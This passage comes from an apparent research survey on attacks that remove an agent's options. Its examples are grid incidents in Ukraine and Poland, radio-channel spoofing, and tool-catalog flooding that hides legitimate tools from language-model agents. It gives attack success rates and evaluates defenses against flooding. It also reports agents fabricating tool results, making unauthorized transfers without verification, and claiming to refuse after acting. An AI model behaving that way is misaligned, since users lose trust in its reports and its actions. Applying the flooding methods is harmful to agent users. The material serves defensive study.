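The attackers used forged commands to open the breakers. Disabling the converters removed the operators' option to close them remotely, and also cut off reports from the substations. The attackers had created the moment when operators would most need to close a breaker, so they didn't have to watch for it. The operators noticed at once and could still act by driving to the substation. An automated agent with a fixed list of remote commands would not have had that alternative.

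An attacker can also remove an emergency action long before anyone needs it. MITRE groups such techniques under "Inhibit Response Function", which covers attacks on alarms, safety systems and operators' ability to step in. Protective functions are usually dormant, so a system can appear to work normally after losing one.

Suppose a fault occurs on one day in a thousand and costs $5 million if the protection doesn't work. Removing the protection then costs an average of $5,000 a day, but on most days nobody sees any effect. The attacker needs to know which action matters in an emergency, but not when the emergency will happen. *Device Restart/Shutdown* (MITRE, 2020) describes a module of the Industroyer malware that makes a type of Siemens protection relay unresponsive until someone restarts it by hand. The module can do this with a single 18-byte message.

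CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, by Poland's national computer emergency team, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland on 29 December 2025. The attackers corrupted or erased the software on the controllers that linked the farms to grid operators, so the operators could no longer control the farms remotely. Nobody had matched the removal of these options to the state of the farms, which went on generating electricity, and the grid stayed stable.

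The attackers had chosen a day of freezing weather and snowstorms. But within each site they damaged devices in order of network address, and at least some of the process was automatic. They seem to have destroyed whatever they could reach instead of looking for the command each farm would need most.

The attackers prepared more at a heat and power plant that supplied about 50,000 residents. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they explored its network for a week before the attack. On the day of the attack, staff found that someone had switched the plant's controllers to "stop" and set a password that prevented staff from switching them back. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and customers lost neither heat nor power.

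Staff noticed the shutdown, but because maintenance was under way, they first blamed a contractor's mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew of similar events that day, but it took more than three months to work out what had happened.

### Disabled actuators

There is less field evidence of attacks on actuators, the parts that carry out commands, such as motors and valves. At the Polish heat and power plant, the attackers connected to two electronic drives, which control the speed of motors, but investigators couldn't determine whether the attackers changed anything. The attackers failed to connect to some drives from another manufacturer, probably because they tried the wrong network port.

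An attacker with remote access to a motor drive could wait for a bad moment to disable it. The controller could normally still send the drive a command, but the command would have no effect, so this is another case of action replacement. A controller that measures the motor's speed would detect the failure quickly, while one that doesn't check whether its commands work might keep sending them. Engineers have long studied how to keep machines running after an actuator fails, and designers can train robots to cope with damaged joints, but most of these failures are accidents.

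### Radio channels that seem occupied

Some radios are allowed to use a licensed channel only while the license holder isn't transmitting. They check for the holder's signal first, and leave the channel if they detect it. In an attack called primary user emulation, someone imitates that signal, for example a television broadcast, so the radios leave a channel that is actually free.

Perfect perception would prevent the harm, so this is an observation attack on the radio as a whole. But a separate component may do the listening and pass a list of free channels to the program that picks one. In that case, the program never receives the false signal, and the attacker has removed an option from its list.

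The attacker can hear which channel the victim is using and follow it when it switches, but usually can't tell how urgent the victim's messages are. The damage also depends on how good the remaining channels are. If three channels can carry 10, 9 and 2 megabits per second, imitating the license holder on the best one slows the victim by only 1 megabit per second, while doing so on the best two slows it by 8. The victim notices that the channels are busy but may not suspect an attack. The evidence comes mainly from theory and laboratory tests.

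### Faults, retired software and new rules

Kujur writes that such attacks "arise naturally", citing hardware failures, changes in regulation, software limits on what an agent may do, and the retirement of APIs (the commands that one program offers to others). All of these can remove options, but normally nobody times them to do the victim the most harm.

The difference affects how much harm to expect. When a company retires an API, the command usually disappears in every situation and after a warning, so developers can re-plan. The victim in Kujur's predator game similarly got around the permanent loss of "up". Random failures are more like the random mask in Leduc poker, which did less than half as much damage as the attacker that saw everything.

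Accidents can still remove an option when it is needed. A storm may cut a communication line just when the grid operator needs it, and a motor is more likely to fail under a heavy load. A new rule that binds only one competitor can also harm it, because its rivals can read the rule and adapt.

An attack can be hard to tell from a fault. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Block Command Message* (2025) recommends looking for a command that doesn't produce the expected change while the device still responds to other messages. Staff should ignore events that fully match approved maintenance. They need to compare the details because, as the Polish plant shows, ongoing maintenance isn't enough to explain a shutdown.

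The timing of the losses is another clue. Suppose a link normally loses one command in twenty, then loses three of the first four emergency commands. If losses were independent, the chance of losing at least three would be about 1 in 2,000. This wouldn't prove an attack, because the emergency itself may have damaged the link.

### Why stop at removal?

An attacker who controls the environment can usually do more than remove options, such as replace the victim's actions. The Ukrainian attackers had to forge commands to cause the blackout, and removed options to make it last longer. CERT Polska likewise concluded that the attackers at the wind and solar farms had enough access to put electricity generation at risk.

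MITRE's examples also support this objection. *Unauthorized Message* (2026), its entry on forged commands, lists eight incidents, groups and pieces of malware, while *Block Operational Technology Message* (2026), its entry on blocked commands, lists two. However, the catalog covers only what investigators have identified, and a blocked command is easy to mistake for a breakdown.

Blocking commands is often easier than forging them. An attacker has to know the protocol and understand what the machine will do to forge a useful command, but can block every command just by breaking something the commands pass through. At most of the Polish farms, the attackers overwrote 240 bytes at the start of a controller's firmware, which made it restart endlessly. Industroyer opened two serial ports, which kept other programs from using them.

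Digital signatures widen this gap. A device that accepts only signed commands will reject a forgery from anyone without the key, but signing a command doesn't stop an intruder from blocking it. MITRE recommends authentication against forged commands. Against blocked ones, it recommends backup channels and limits on which devices can connect. An intruder on the network who could previously change commands may only be able to block or delay them once they are signed. Signatures don't help much when the intruder controls an operator's workstation, as in Ukraine, because that machine can send valid commands.

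Blocking a particular command is harder than blocking all of them. If the link is encrypted, a jammer may be able to detect a message but not tell which command it contains. An intruder on a gateway, the computer that connects two parts of a network, may be able to block commands selectively. MITRE advises staff to watch gateways for new firewall rules that drop certain commands based on their content and let other traffic through. Such filtering is the closest industrial equivalent of Kujur's mask, but neither of MITRE's two examples of blocked commands used it. The Ukrainian attackers disabled whole converters, and Industroyer tied up whole serial ports.

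## Hiding tools from language-model agents

A company that runs a platform can remove an agent's options by deleting them. An outsider who can only add entries can sometimes get the same result, because many language-model agents work from a short extract of a very long list.

### The short list

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are programs for tasks such as checking an email address, planning a route or sending money. Each tool has a name and a description, which the model reads before choosing. Catalogs of tools have grown far beyond what a model can read at once. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that one platform, mcp.so, gathered more than 20,000 tools in about a year, and another, skillsmp, more than 934,000 within several months.

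Many systems therefore put a retriever between the catalog and the model. It uses an embedding $\phi$, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The distance between a request $q$ and a tool $t$ is

$$d(q,t) = 1 - \cos\big(\phi(q), \phi(t)\big)$$

The retriever passes only the $k$ closest tools to the model, which calls one of them or answers without a tool. The agent's available set is therefore these $k$ tools plus the option of calling none. If $k$ is 5, the agent can't choose the sixth-ranked tool, however useful it is.

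Suppose a list holds the five tools closest to a request, at distances of 0.45, 0.47, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.55. Someone publishes four new tools, all at a distance of 0.30. They push the last four tools off the list, but the one at 0.45 stays. A fifth new tool at 0.30 pushes that one off too. The new tools fill the whole list once the fifth-closest of them is closer than the closest legitimate tool.

Crowding displaces the least relevant tools first and the most relevant one last. This is the opposite order from a well-chosen mask, which removes the best action first.

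### Flooding a catalog

In *ToolFlood*, Jawad and Brunel (2026) tested how well this works. Their attacker can publish up to a few hundred tools in an open catalog, such as mcp.so or the GPT Store, where publishing requires little more than a free account or a cheap domain name. The attacker has no access to the retriever, can't see which tools it returns and doesn't know which legitimate tools are in the catalog. But it has sample requests of the kind it wants to intercept, and a different embedding model to stand in for the retriever's.

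The attacker places each tool close to many similar requests, so that a modest number of tools can fill all five slots for a whole category. The researchers used ten categories, including email validation, route planning and air quality. In each category, the attacker worked from 100 sample requests, and the researchers tested the attack on 50 others.

They measured the share of requests for which the attacker's tools took every slot and the share for which the agent chose one of those tools. The table gives the results on ToolBench, a catalog of 11,759 tools. The ranges in the last column cover GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini.

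| Attack | Tools added | Every slot taken | Attacker's tool chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted flooding | 200 | 0% | 0.2–1% |
| Attack on document search, adapted to tools | 100 | 82% | 91–92% |
| Targeted flooding | 145 on average | 91% | 95–96% |

Untargeted flooding failed because 200 arbitrary tools are rarely close to any particular request. The targeted tools made up only about 1.2% of the catalog, but each attack covered a single category. Flooding all ten categories at the same rate would take about 1,450 tools, or 12% of the catalog. The test requests came from the categories the attacker had prepared for, so the results don't show how the flood would affect other requests.

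Shortening, lengthening or paraphrasing the requests within a category changed the share of hijacked choices by less than 2 percentage points. The attacker also didn't need a good copy of the retriever. With 30 tools and a small stand-in model, the attacker filled every slot for 73% of requests, even when the real retriever had been specially trained to match requests with tools.

The attacker needs more tools to fill a longer list. In one test, an attacker with 145 tools filled every slot of a five-slot list for 82% of requests, but every slot of a ten-slot list for only 52%. Reaching 82% with ten slots took 311 tools.

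The effect of smaller floods is less certain. In one comparison in the paper, using ToolBench with GPT-4o-mini making the choice, a flood of 30 tools filled every slot for 84% of requests. A breakdown by category, apparently under the same conditions, averages 41%. The rate of hijacked choices is 93% in the comparison and 79% in the breakdown. Jawad and Brunel don't explain the differences.

### Winning a place and winning the choice

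The same breakdown shows that the attacker often doesn't need to hide anything. For financial requests, the attacker's tools filled every slot only 16% of the time, but the agent chose one of them 82% of the time. So in at least 66% of cases, the agent picked an attacker's tool while at least one legitimate tool was still on the list.

Earlier attacks relied on this kind of competition. Jawad and Brunel describe several, including ToolHijacker, the Attractive Metadata Attack and ToolTweak, which alter a malicious tool's name or description so that the model chooses it over the others on the list. These attacks assume that the legitimate tools remain visible, and their success depends on how the particular model responds to the altered text. A model given a completely flooded list, by contrast, has no legitimate tool to choose.

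The researchers compared two of these attacks with flooding in a much smaller catalog of 199 tools. With ten added tools and GPT-4o choosing, the three attacks hijacked almost the same share of choices:

| Attack | Every slot taken | Attacker's tool chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive Metadata Attack | 45.4% | 76.6% |
| ToolTweak | 28.2% | 75.1% |
| Targeted flooding | 76.0% | 77.2% |

Flooding hid the legitimate tools far more often, but this barely affected the agent's choices. With 30 tools, flooding had a clearer lead, hijacking 87.8% of choices, compared with 80.0% and 74.0% for the other two.

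All of these results assume that the malicious tools are among those the retriever searches. In the setting Hu and colleagues describe, a user first installs tools from a platform, and the agent chooses only among those. Flooding the platform would then affect the agent only if the user installed the attacker's tools. Flooding therefore mainly threatens agents that search an open catalog directly.

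### Is this removal?

For the model, a flood is much like the removal that Kujur studied, because the request is unchanged but the useful tools disappear before the model chooses. The tools still exist in the catalog, though, and an agent that has a tool's name might be able to call it anyway, or might find it by searching again in different words. If the system permits neither, the tools count as removed rather than hidden.

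The flood also breaks the rule that a mask may only shorten the list, because the attacker fills the empty places with its own tools. This gives the attacker more power, since a mask can at worst leave the agent with the most harmful of its existing actions, whereas the attacker decides what its own tools do. The tools in the experiment did nothing, so choosing one only made the task fail, but tools in a real attack could steal data.

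The classification also depends on whether we count the retriever as part of the victim. If the victim is the language model alone, the flood changes its set of available tools. If the victim includes the retriever, it still has access to the whole catalog, and the flood is closer to an observation attack because misleading descriptions cause the retriever to select the wrong tools.

Kujur counts each masked information state against the attacker's budget, so masking one state doesn't reduce the budget needed to mask the next. But a published tool can take a slot in the list for many different requests, including ones the attacker never saw.

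### Defenses at the retriever

Jawad and Brunel tested six defenses against 100 added tools, with GPT-4o making the choice.

| Defense | What it does | Every slot taken | Attacker's tool chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Prompt-injection filter | Drops descriptions that look like hidden instructions to the model | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Hybrid search | Also scores matching keywords | 85.6% | 84.2% |
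| Removing near-duplicates | Drops tools very similar to a higher-ranked one | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| Diversity reranking | Favors tools that differ from those already picked | 40.2% | 74.6% |
| Reputation | Lowers the rank of tools with a poor record | 56.2% | 68.8% |
| Publisher cap | Allows two tools per publisher on the list | 0% | 41.4% |

The filter had no effect because the attacker's descriptions contained no hidden instructions and described tools that seemed to fit the request. Removing near-duplicates did little to protect the agent's choices because the attacker's tools differed from each other.

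Diversity reranking more than halved the share of completely flooded lists but lowered hijacked choices by only about 10 percentage points. It picks the closest tool first and applies the diversity rule only to the rest, so an attacker's tool often kept the top place. When one user asked how to track their learning progress, reranking raised the number of legitimate tools on the list from one to four, but an attacker's "learning plan creator" stayed first.

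The reputation test favored the defender because it gave every legitimate tool a perfect score of 1 and every attacker's tool 0.3. In a real catalog, a new legitimate tool would also start without a record.

The publisher cap ended removal completely because it limited the attacker to two of the five slots. The attacker still won 41.4% of choices, all in competition with visible alternatives. The cap worked this well only because all the attacker's tools came from one account, and three accounts would be enough to fill all five slots.

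Checking publishers' identities would make extra accounts harder to get, though attackers can also steal accounts. Jawad and Brunel cite a worm that spread through npm, a registry of JavaScript software, in September 2025. It used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of more than 500 packages under their legitimate names.

An agent can also protect itself by declining every tool on its list, but this was rare. GPT-4o declined for 2.0% of requests before the attack and 7.0% during it. Under attack, it chose the attacker's tool for 84.8% of requests and a legitimate tool for only about 8%. Declining counts as a failed attack in these figures, although the user's task fails either way.

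### What agents do when a tool is missing

A flooded list contains tools that seem suitable. Other researchers have tested the simpler case in which the needed tool is missing and no suitable tool replaces it.

When a tool is missing, stopping isn't always an agent's best response. Under the scoring rules in *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, an agent passes if it offers a valid workaround or partial completion with an explanation, or if it clearly states that the tool is missing. It fails if it pretends to call the missing tool, uses an unrelated one or gives no explanation. If an attacker has flooded the tool list, an agent looking for a workaround would probably find one of the attacker's tools.

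*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks. In one category, the agent had the tools it needed for the first task in each pair but not for the second. To pass, it had to act on the first and explicitly refuse or ask for clarification on the second. The pass rate averaged 67% and ranged from 38% for GPT-4o to 96.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, stopped correctly on the second task in every pair where they had managed the first.

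This was the easiest of the study's eight categories. When the tool was present but failed during the task, the average fell to 56%. Across all categories, agents stopped properly in about 60% of the tasks where they should have. In 18%, they avoided the harmful action without telling the user there was a problem, and in 20% they carried on and delivered a confident but wrong result. In the remaining 2.6%, they took the action and then claimed to have refused.

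Some of the most worrying failures involved a missing safety check. In a simulation, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a verification tool was missing but still made unauthorized $500 transfers. An attacker could therefore cause harm by removing only the verification tool.

Agents can also invent the missing tool's output. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a test of 500 prompts that ask the model to run code, read a file or query a database without giving it a tool to do so. Mythos 5 avoided inventing a result in 87% of cases, compared with 95% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic built the set from prompts on which an older model hallucinated, so the models probably invent results less often in ordinary use. The *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous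 models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task.

The problem can look different when an agent works through a screen. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes agents that, when given impossible goals, made up buttons or other interface elements, skipped the steps they couldn't do, or reported success too early.

Models seem to do worse with an irrelevant tool than with none. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked small open models questions that required a particular missing tool. The models had either no tools or a single irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The table gives the share of responses in which the model invented a tool. The last column also counts responses in which it misused the irrelevant one.

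| Model | No tools | One irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.5% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |

Part of the increase may be because a model can fail in two ways in the last column. Reinforcement learning on tool use also raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate with no tools from 34.8% to 41.4% when the model acted directly, and to 90.2% when it had to reason before acting. These models are much weaker than current ones, so the comparisons are more informative than the rates. The irrelevant-tool condition is closer to a flooded list than the no-tool condition is, but an attacker's tools would be harder to reject because they appear to fit the request.

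Agents can often recover from choosing the wrong tool if a better one is available. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) inserted a wrong tool call partway through a task. GPT-4o's completion rate fell only from 84.2% to 82.3%, although the small Llama 3.1-8B fell from 75.5% to 61.1%. If the attacker's tools filled the entire list, the agent could only switch from one of them to another.

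A clear error message can help agents respond correctly when a tool is missing or fails. In an example from *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), an agent received a message that its distance calculator was not available and correctly replied that it couldn't calculate the distance with the tools it had. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) cites a finding by Sethi and colleagues that an explicit error flag stopped agents from inventing results when ordinary tools failed. The paper adds that a search tool can't provide such a flag because it cannot detect that its search has failed.

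A retriever that always returns the five closest tools, however far they are from the request, can't report that nothing suitable exists. A maximum distance would let it do so, which could help when a tool is missing. It wouldn't stop an attacker from flooding the results with their own tools, because those tools are closer to the request than the legitimate ones they displace.

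## Defences and what they can recover

A publisher cap acts on the list of tools before the agent reads it. Most other defences help only after an option has been removed. They can use better planning to recover what the victim loses by using its remaining options badly, but none can recover what it loses because the missing option was valuable.

In Kuhn poker, if the attack forces the victim to fold the king to a bet, re-planning recovers the whole loss. If the attack forces it to bet with the jack, it loses 2/9 of a chip per hand to a good opponent, and only stopping the attacker from removing the check can prevent that loss.

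### Protecting the list

Kujur gives the attacker the powers of a platform that controls what an agent can do. A defender could divide those powers by having one program work out the legal actions from the rules and another, run by someone else, compare them with the list the agent receives and record any difference. In poker the legal moves depend only on the betting, which both players see, so this check would catch every removal. Kujur didn't test this kind of protection.

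Detecting a removal doesn't restore the option. If the table won't accept an unlisted fold, the agent still can't fold, though it could stop playing or alert its operator after losing one hand instead of thousands. A digital signature on the list would reveal whether someone shortened it on the way to the agent, but not whether the platform shortened it before signing. An operator could also require two people to approve each removal, which would make an insider's attack harder but delay the removal of a dangerous action when speed matters.

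A defender who can't protect everything has to choose. In Kuhn poker, we can calculate the worst value an attacker can force when some options are out of its reach:

| What the attacker can't remove | Worst value for the victim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −4/3 |
| "Pass", in all six information states | −1 |
| Either action with the jack | −1 |
| Either action with the queen | −1 |
| Either action with the king | −1/2 |

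Protecting the king's two information states helps the victim most by far. The attacker's best remaining mask forces the victim to bet with the jack, and to pass and then fold with the queen. Over the six deals, the victim loses 4 chips with the jack and 2 with the queen, but wins 3 by betting with the king. To exploit the forced bets with the jack, the opponent has to call with the queen, and those calls lose when the victim holds the king.

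Ranking single removals by the damage they do would have led a defender to protect the wrong card, the jack, because the two most damaging removals both involve it. Kujur suggests protecting the states where reach probability times value gap is largest, but at equilibrium that measure never ranks the king above the jack either. A defender has to consider combinations of removals, just as an attacker does.

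In Leduc poker, protecting only "check" and "fold" from masking would let the first player limit its loss to the 1-chip ante. This would have saved Kujur's DQN victims more than half of what they lost under learned masks, provided the victims learned to use those two moves.

### Telling the agent what is missing

Robot designers have worked on a similar problem for years because joints break. A broken joint is, strictly speaking, action replacement rather than masking, but the robot still has to manage without something it relied on.

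Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Fault-Aware Robust Control via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a three-fingered robot hand to turn a valve by 180 degrees with one or two of its nine joints stuck. Training alternated between two steps:

1. The robot practiced for a number of episodes with a particular set of joints damaged.
2. A greedy search looked for damage that the current policy handled badly. It tried each joint in turn, kept the one whose failure hurt most, and then looked for the worst joint to add.

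For two joints, the search needs 17 trials instead of the 36 it would take to try every pair. The search can miss a pair that is harmful only in combination, like the two king removals in Kuhn poker. Yang and colleagues accepted this because they needed damage that was hard to handle, but not necessarily the worst possible.

The policy also received a list of which joints worked. Without this list, training never produced a policy that could do the task.

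The trained policy went straight from simulation to a real hand, where it coped with most pairs of damaged joints over ten trials each. A policy from ordinary training failed on the real hand even when every joint worked, so part of the trained policy's advantage there came from handling the move out of simulation better. But the trained policy also did better in simulation, where that move isn't a factor. With random errors added to every command, it succeeded in 77% of 30 attempts on the real hand, compared with 10% for the ordinary policy, so it also tolerated noise better.

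Yang and colleagues left out damage that made the task impossible, such as a finger stuck at an angle that jams the valve. They also left out failures of three joints at once because some of those can't be overcome, but an attacker would look for both kinds of damage.

A robot doesn't always need information about its faults. Okamoto, Kera and Kawamoto (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Curriculum Dynamics Randomization for Fault-Tolerant Robot Control*, trained a simulated four-legged robot without any such information. In each episode, they multiplied the output of one leg's actuator by a number $k$, where 0 means a dead actuator and 1 a healthy one. When they drew $k$ at random from 0 to 1.5, the robot did worse than one trained without faults, whether or not the test included damage.

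The result depended on the order of training. Training worked best when it started with a dead actuator and raised $k$ by 0.01 whenever the robot's average result beat its previous best. Starting with easy conditions and making them harder worked less well, apparently because the robot ended training in conditions where it could barely learn to walk. So the failure that Yang and colleagues saw without fault information may depend on the task and training schedule.

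### What robot research added in 2026

The policy of Yang and colleagues needs a separate system to diagnose the joints, but more recent robots do this themselves. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), Zhang, Wang and Zuo trained a network to estimate each joint's remaining strength, from 0 to 1, by comparing the last ten commands with what the robot then did. The policy receives these estimates and can shift work to the healthier joints.

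They compared it with a policy trained without faults and with one trained on the same faults but without the estimates. The first three rows of the table give average rewards and the last two give success rates, all measured in simulation with damaged joints.

| Task | No fault training | Faults, no estimates | Faults and estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
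| Four-legged robot, flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Simple walking figure | 633 | 642 | 776 |
| Arm stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
| Arm picking up objects | 40.6% | 42.0% | 46.5% |

Training with faults alone helped little in most of these tasks, and most of the gain came from the estimates. The faults were drawn from a grid of joints and severities, not from a search for the worst ones. Even so, the policy with estimates did no better than the one trained without faults in about 16% of the conditions for the two-legged robot and 18% for the arm.

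*FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a real four-legged robot with an arm on its back. One network identifies the faulty leg joint, in about 0.05 seconds in the example shown. Another changes the posture commanded by the arm's controller so that the robot doesn't lean on the faulty leg. In simulation, with one joint completely without power, the robot stayed upright in 81% of trials on average. That fell to 53% when the leg controller received no fault information, and to 29% for an earlier controller with no fault tolerance.

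In the physical tests, the robot had to pick up an object from the floor and put it on a table, with 20 attempts per condition. With a weakened joint and a 50 cm table, it succeeded 19 times. With a locked joint (a fault it had never trained on) and a 90 cm table, it stayed upright 14 times but placed the object only 9 times. Zhong and colleagues explain that the robot has to tilt steeply upward to reach 90 cm, but the posture network limits the tilt to prevent a fall. The defence therefore gives up some tasks to keep the robot upright, and it handles only one faulty joint at a time.

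These methods only partly carry over to a mask like Kujur's. A broken knee usually stays broken for the whole episode, so a robot that detects it also knows what it will be missing later. A mask can remove different actions in different states, so seeing which actions are missing in one state reveals little about the next. The poker player that has to fold the king because "call" is missing needs to know this at the opening, when both of its actions are still available and it can bet first. A useful warning would have to describe the whole mask, or at least predict it.

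### Training a team on well-timed faults

Training can also let an adversary choose when faults occur. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this for teams of agents that share a reward. Its method, MARTA, adds two learners to training. At each step, a "Switcher" decides whether a teammate should malfunction, and which one. An "Adversary" then picks that agent's action, either at random or to do as much harm as possible, while the rest of the team responds.

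Each fault subtracts a fixed penalty $c$ from the Switcher's reward. If $c$ is 1, the Switcher gains from causing a fault that would lower the team's reward by 3, but not from one that would lower it by 0.5. Without the penalty, the Switcher could cause faults everywhere, and the team would learn to be too cautious. In a traffic simulation, the Switcher concentrated its faults at intersections and at the points where cars enter and leave. A limit on the number of faults can replace the penalty.

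Mguni and colleagues report that MARTA improved final performance by up to 117% in StarCraft battles, 45% in a food-gathering game and 21% in a chasing game. They also prove that a version of the method that uses tables or simple linear functions converges to a solution of the game between the team and the Switcher. The proof doesn't cover the neural networks used in the experiments.

MARTA replaces actions rather than removing them, and Kujur notes that guarantees for such methods don't directly cover masks. The two attacks are partly linked, however, because unlimited replacement can imitate any mask on a fixed policy. If a team could withstand every replacement of one member's actions at k moments, it could also withstand any mask on that member that takes effect at k or fewer moments. Real teams fall short of this because training finds only some of the bad replacements. A natural next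 experiment would be to let the Switcher remove actions instead.

### Redundancy and the second-best action

An agent can also prefer states that leave it several good options. If it expects the attacker to remove up to $m$ actions per visit, it can value each state by its $(m+1)$-th best action, as in the modified Bellman equation.

This caution lowers the average value when attacks are rare. In the earlier example, one removal lowers the value of state A from 10 to 9 and that of state B from 12 to 1. If the attack happens with probability $p$, A is worth $10 - p$ on average and B is worth $12 - 11p$, so the cautious choice, A, is better only when $p$ is above 0.2.

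Spare options help only if they are good and the same attack doesn't remove them too. B has as many actions as A, but its other two are nearly worthless. Two tools on the same server are poor backups for each other because an attack on the server can remove both. Kujur recommends redundancy at the most important decisions but didn't test it.

Redundancy also requires the agent to identify the best remaining action. When an attack removes its first choice, the agent depends on a ranking it rarely uses, and one common kind of robust training seems to damage that ranking.

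Korkmaz (2021), in *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*, made Atari-playing agents take their second-ranked action in randomly chosen states. Agents trained to resist falsified observations lost more of their score than ordinary agents. Korkmaz (2026), in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the test and also made agents take their last-ranked action. The table gives the average loss, where 0 means no loss and 1 means the lowest possible score.

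| Game | Ordinary agent, second choice | Ordinary agent, last choice | Robust agent, second choice | Robust agent, last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| RoadRunner | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Freeway | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

In all three games, the robust agents did better with the action they ranked last than with the one they ranked second. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between agents. One agent could lose more than another because its first choice mattered more, but that can't explain why an agent does better with its last choice than its second.

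The cause is a penalty in the robust training that discourages the agent from rating any other action close to the top-ranked one when the observation changes slightly. The closest is usually the second-best action. Korkmaz constructed a case where this penalty reverses the order of the second- and third-best actions. In one version, three actions are truly worth 1, 0.10 and 0.09, but the penalty is smaller if the agent rates them at 1.1, 0.09 and 0.099. The best action still comes first, so the agent plays normally.

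An attacker that removes the top action would expose this mistake. Korkmaz forced the agent to take its second choice in random states, and an attacker that chose the states could presumably do more harm. Designers who train an agent against false observations should therefore also check how it plays when its first choice is unavailable.

### Random removal during training

The simplest defense is to remove actions at random while the agent learns, in the hope that it stops relying on any one of them. Kujur tried two versions in Leduc poker, and then attacked the victims with a learned mask:

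| Training | Victim's average reward |
|---|---|
| Standard | −2.45 ± 0.60 |
| Action dropout | −1.82 ± 0.31 |
| Random mask ensemble | −2.64 ± 0.54 |

Dropout removes actions at random during play, while the ensemble uses a set of random masks that persist. Dropout seems to have saved the victim 0.63 chips per hand, about a quarter of its loss, but the uncertainty in that difference is about ±0.68, so the true effect could be zero. The ensemble did slightly worse than standard training, by much less than the uncertainty. Kujur concludes that dropout "helps modestly", which is possible, but confirming it would take more runs.

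Training with random removal can also produce the wrong policy. Suppose that in the earlier two-state example, training removes "up" on 20% of visits. Going back and forth then averages 0.65 per step, compared with 0.5 for staying, so the agent correctly learns to go back and forth, even though this is the wrong policy against an attacker that later removes "up" every time.

In the robot experiments, too, practice with random faults usually did little good by itself, and sometimes did harm.

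### What sleeping bandits guarantee

A separate line of research proves guarantees for learners whose available options change over time. In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly picks one of several "arms" and sees only the loss from that arm. There are no states, so a choice doesn't affect later rounds. In a *sleeping* bandit, only some of the arms are available in each round.

Nguyen and Mehta (2024), in *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits*, let an adversary choose both the available arms and their losses, which lie between 0 and 1. They measure the learner's regret separately against each arm $a$:

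$$R(a) = \sum_{t\,:\,a \text{ is available}} \big(\text{learner's loss in round } t - \text{loss of } a \text{ in round } t\big)$$

The main algorithm gives each arm a weight based on how much better the arm seems to have done than the learner. It picks among the available arms in proportion to their weights, and doesn't change an arm's weight while the arm is unavailable. With $K$ arms, at most $A$ available at once, and $T$ rounds, the expected regret against any arm is at most about $\sqrt{2TA\ln K}$ when the learning rate is set well. For ten arms, three available at a time and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 372, or 0.04 per round. The best previous bound was larger by a factor of roughly $K$.

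The guarantee is weak for an arm that is seldom available. If an emergency option appears in only 100 of the 10,000 rounds, the regret against it can't exceed 100 anyway, so a bound of 372 adds no information. Nguyen and Mehta proved that this problem is partly unavoidable. For any algorithm with the best possible overall bound, there is a case where the regret against some arm grows in proportion to the number of rounds in which that arm is available.

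A stricter test compares the learner with the best rule for choosing an arm from each possible set of available arms. Saha, Gaillard and Valko (2020) use this test in *Improved Sleeping Bandits with Stochastic Actions Sets and Adversarial Rewards*, where the losses are adversarial but the available sets are random. If each arm's availability is independent of the others, their algorithm's regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. With ten arms, though, their explicit bound only becomes informative after about 45 million rounds. They note that the problem is NP-hard when an adversary controls both the sets and the losses.

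Like the regret bound for changing action sets described earlier, both guarantees cover only how well the learner chooses from the arms it is offered. Suppose one arm always loses 0.1, another always loses 0.9, and the attacker offers only the second. The learner has no regret by either measure, but it loses nine times as much as it would with both arms available.
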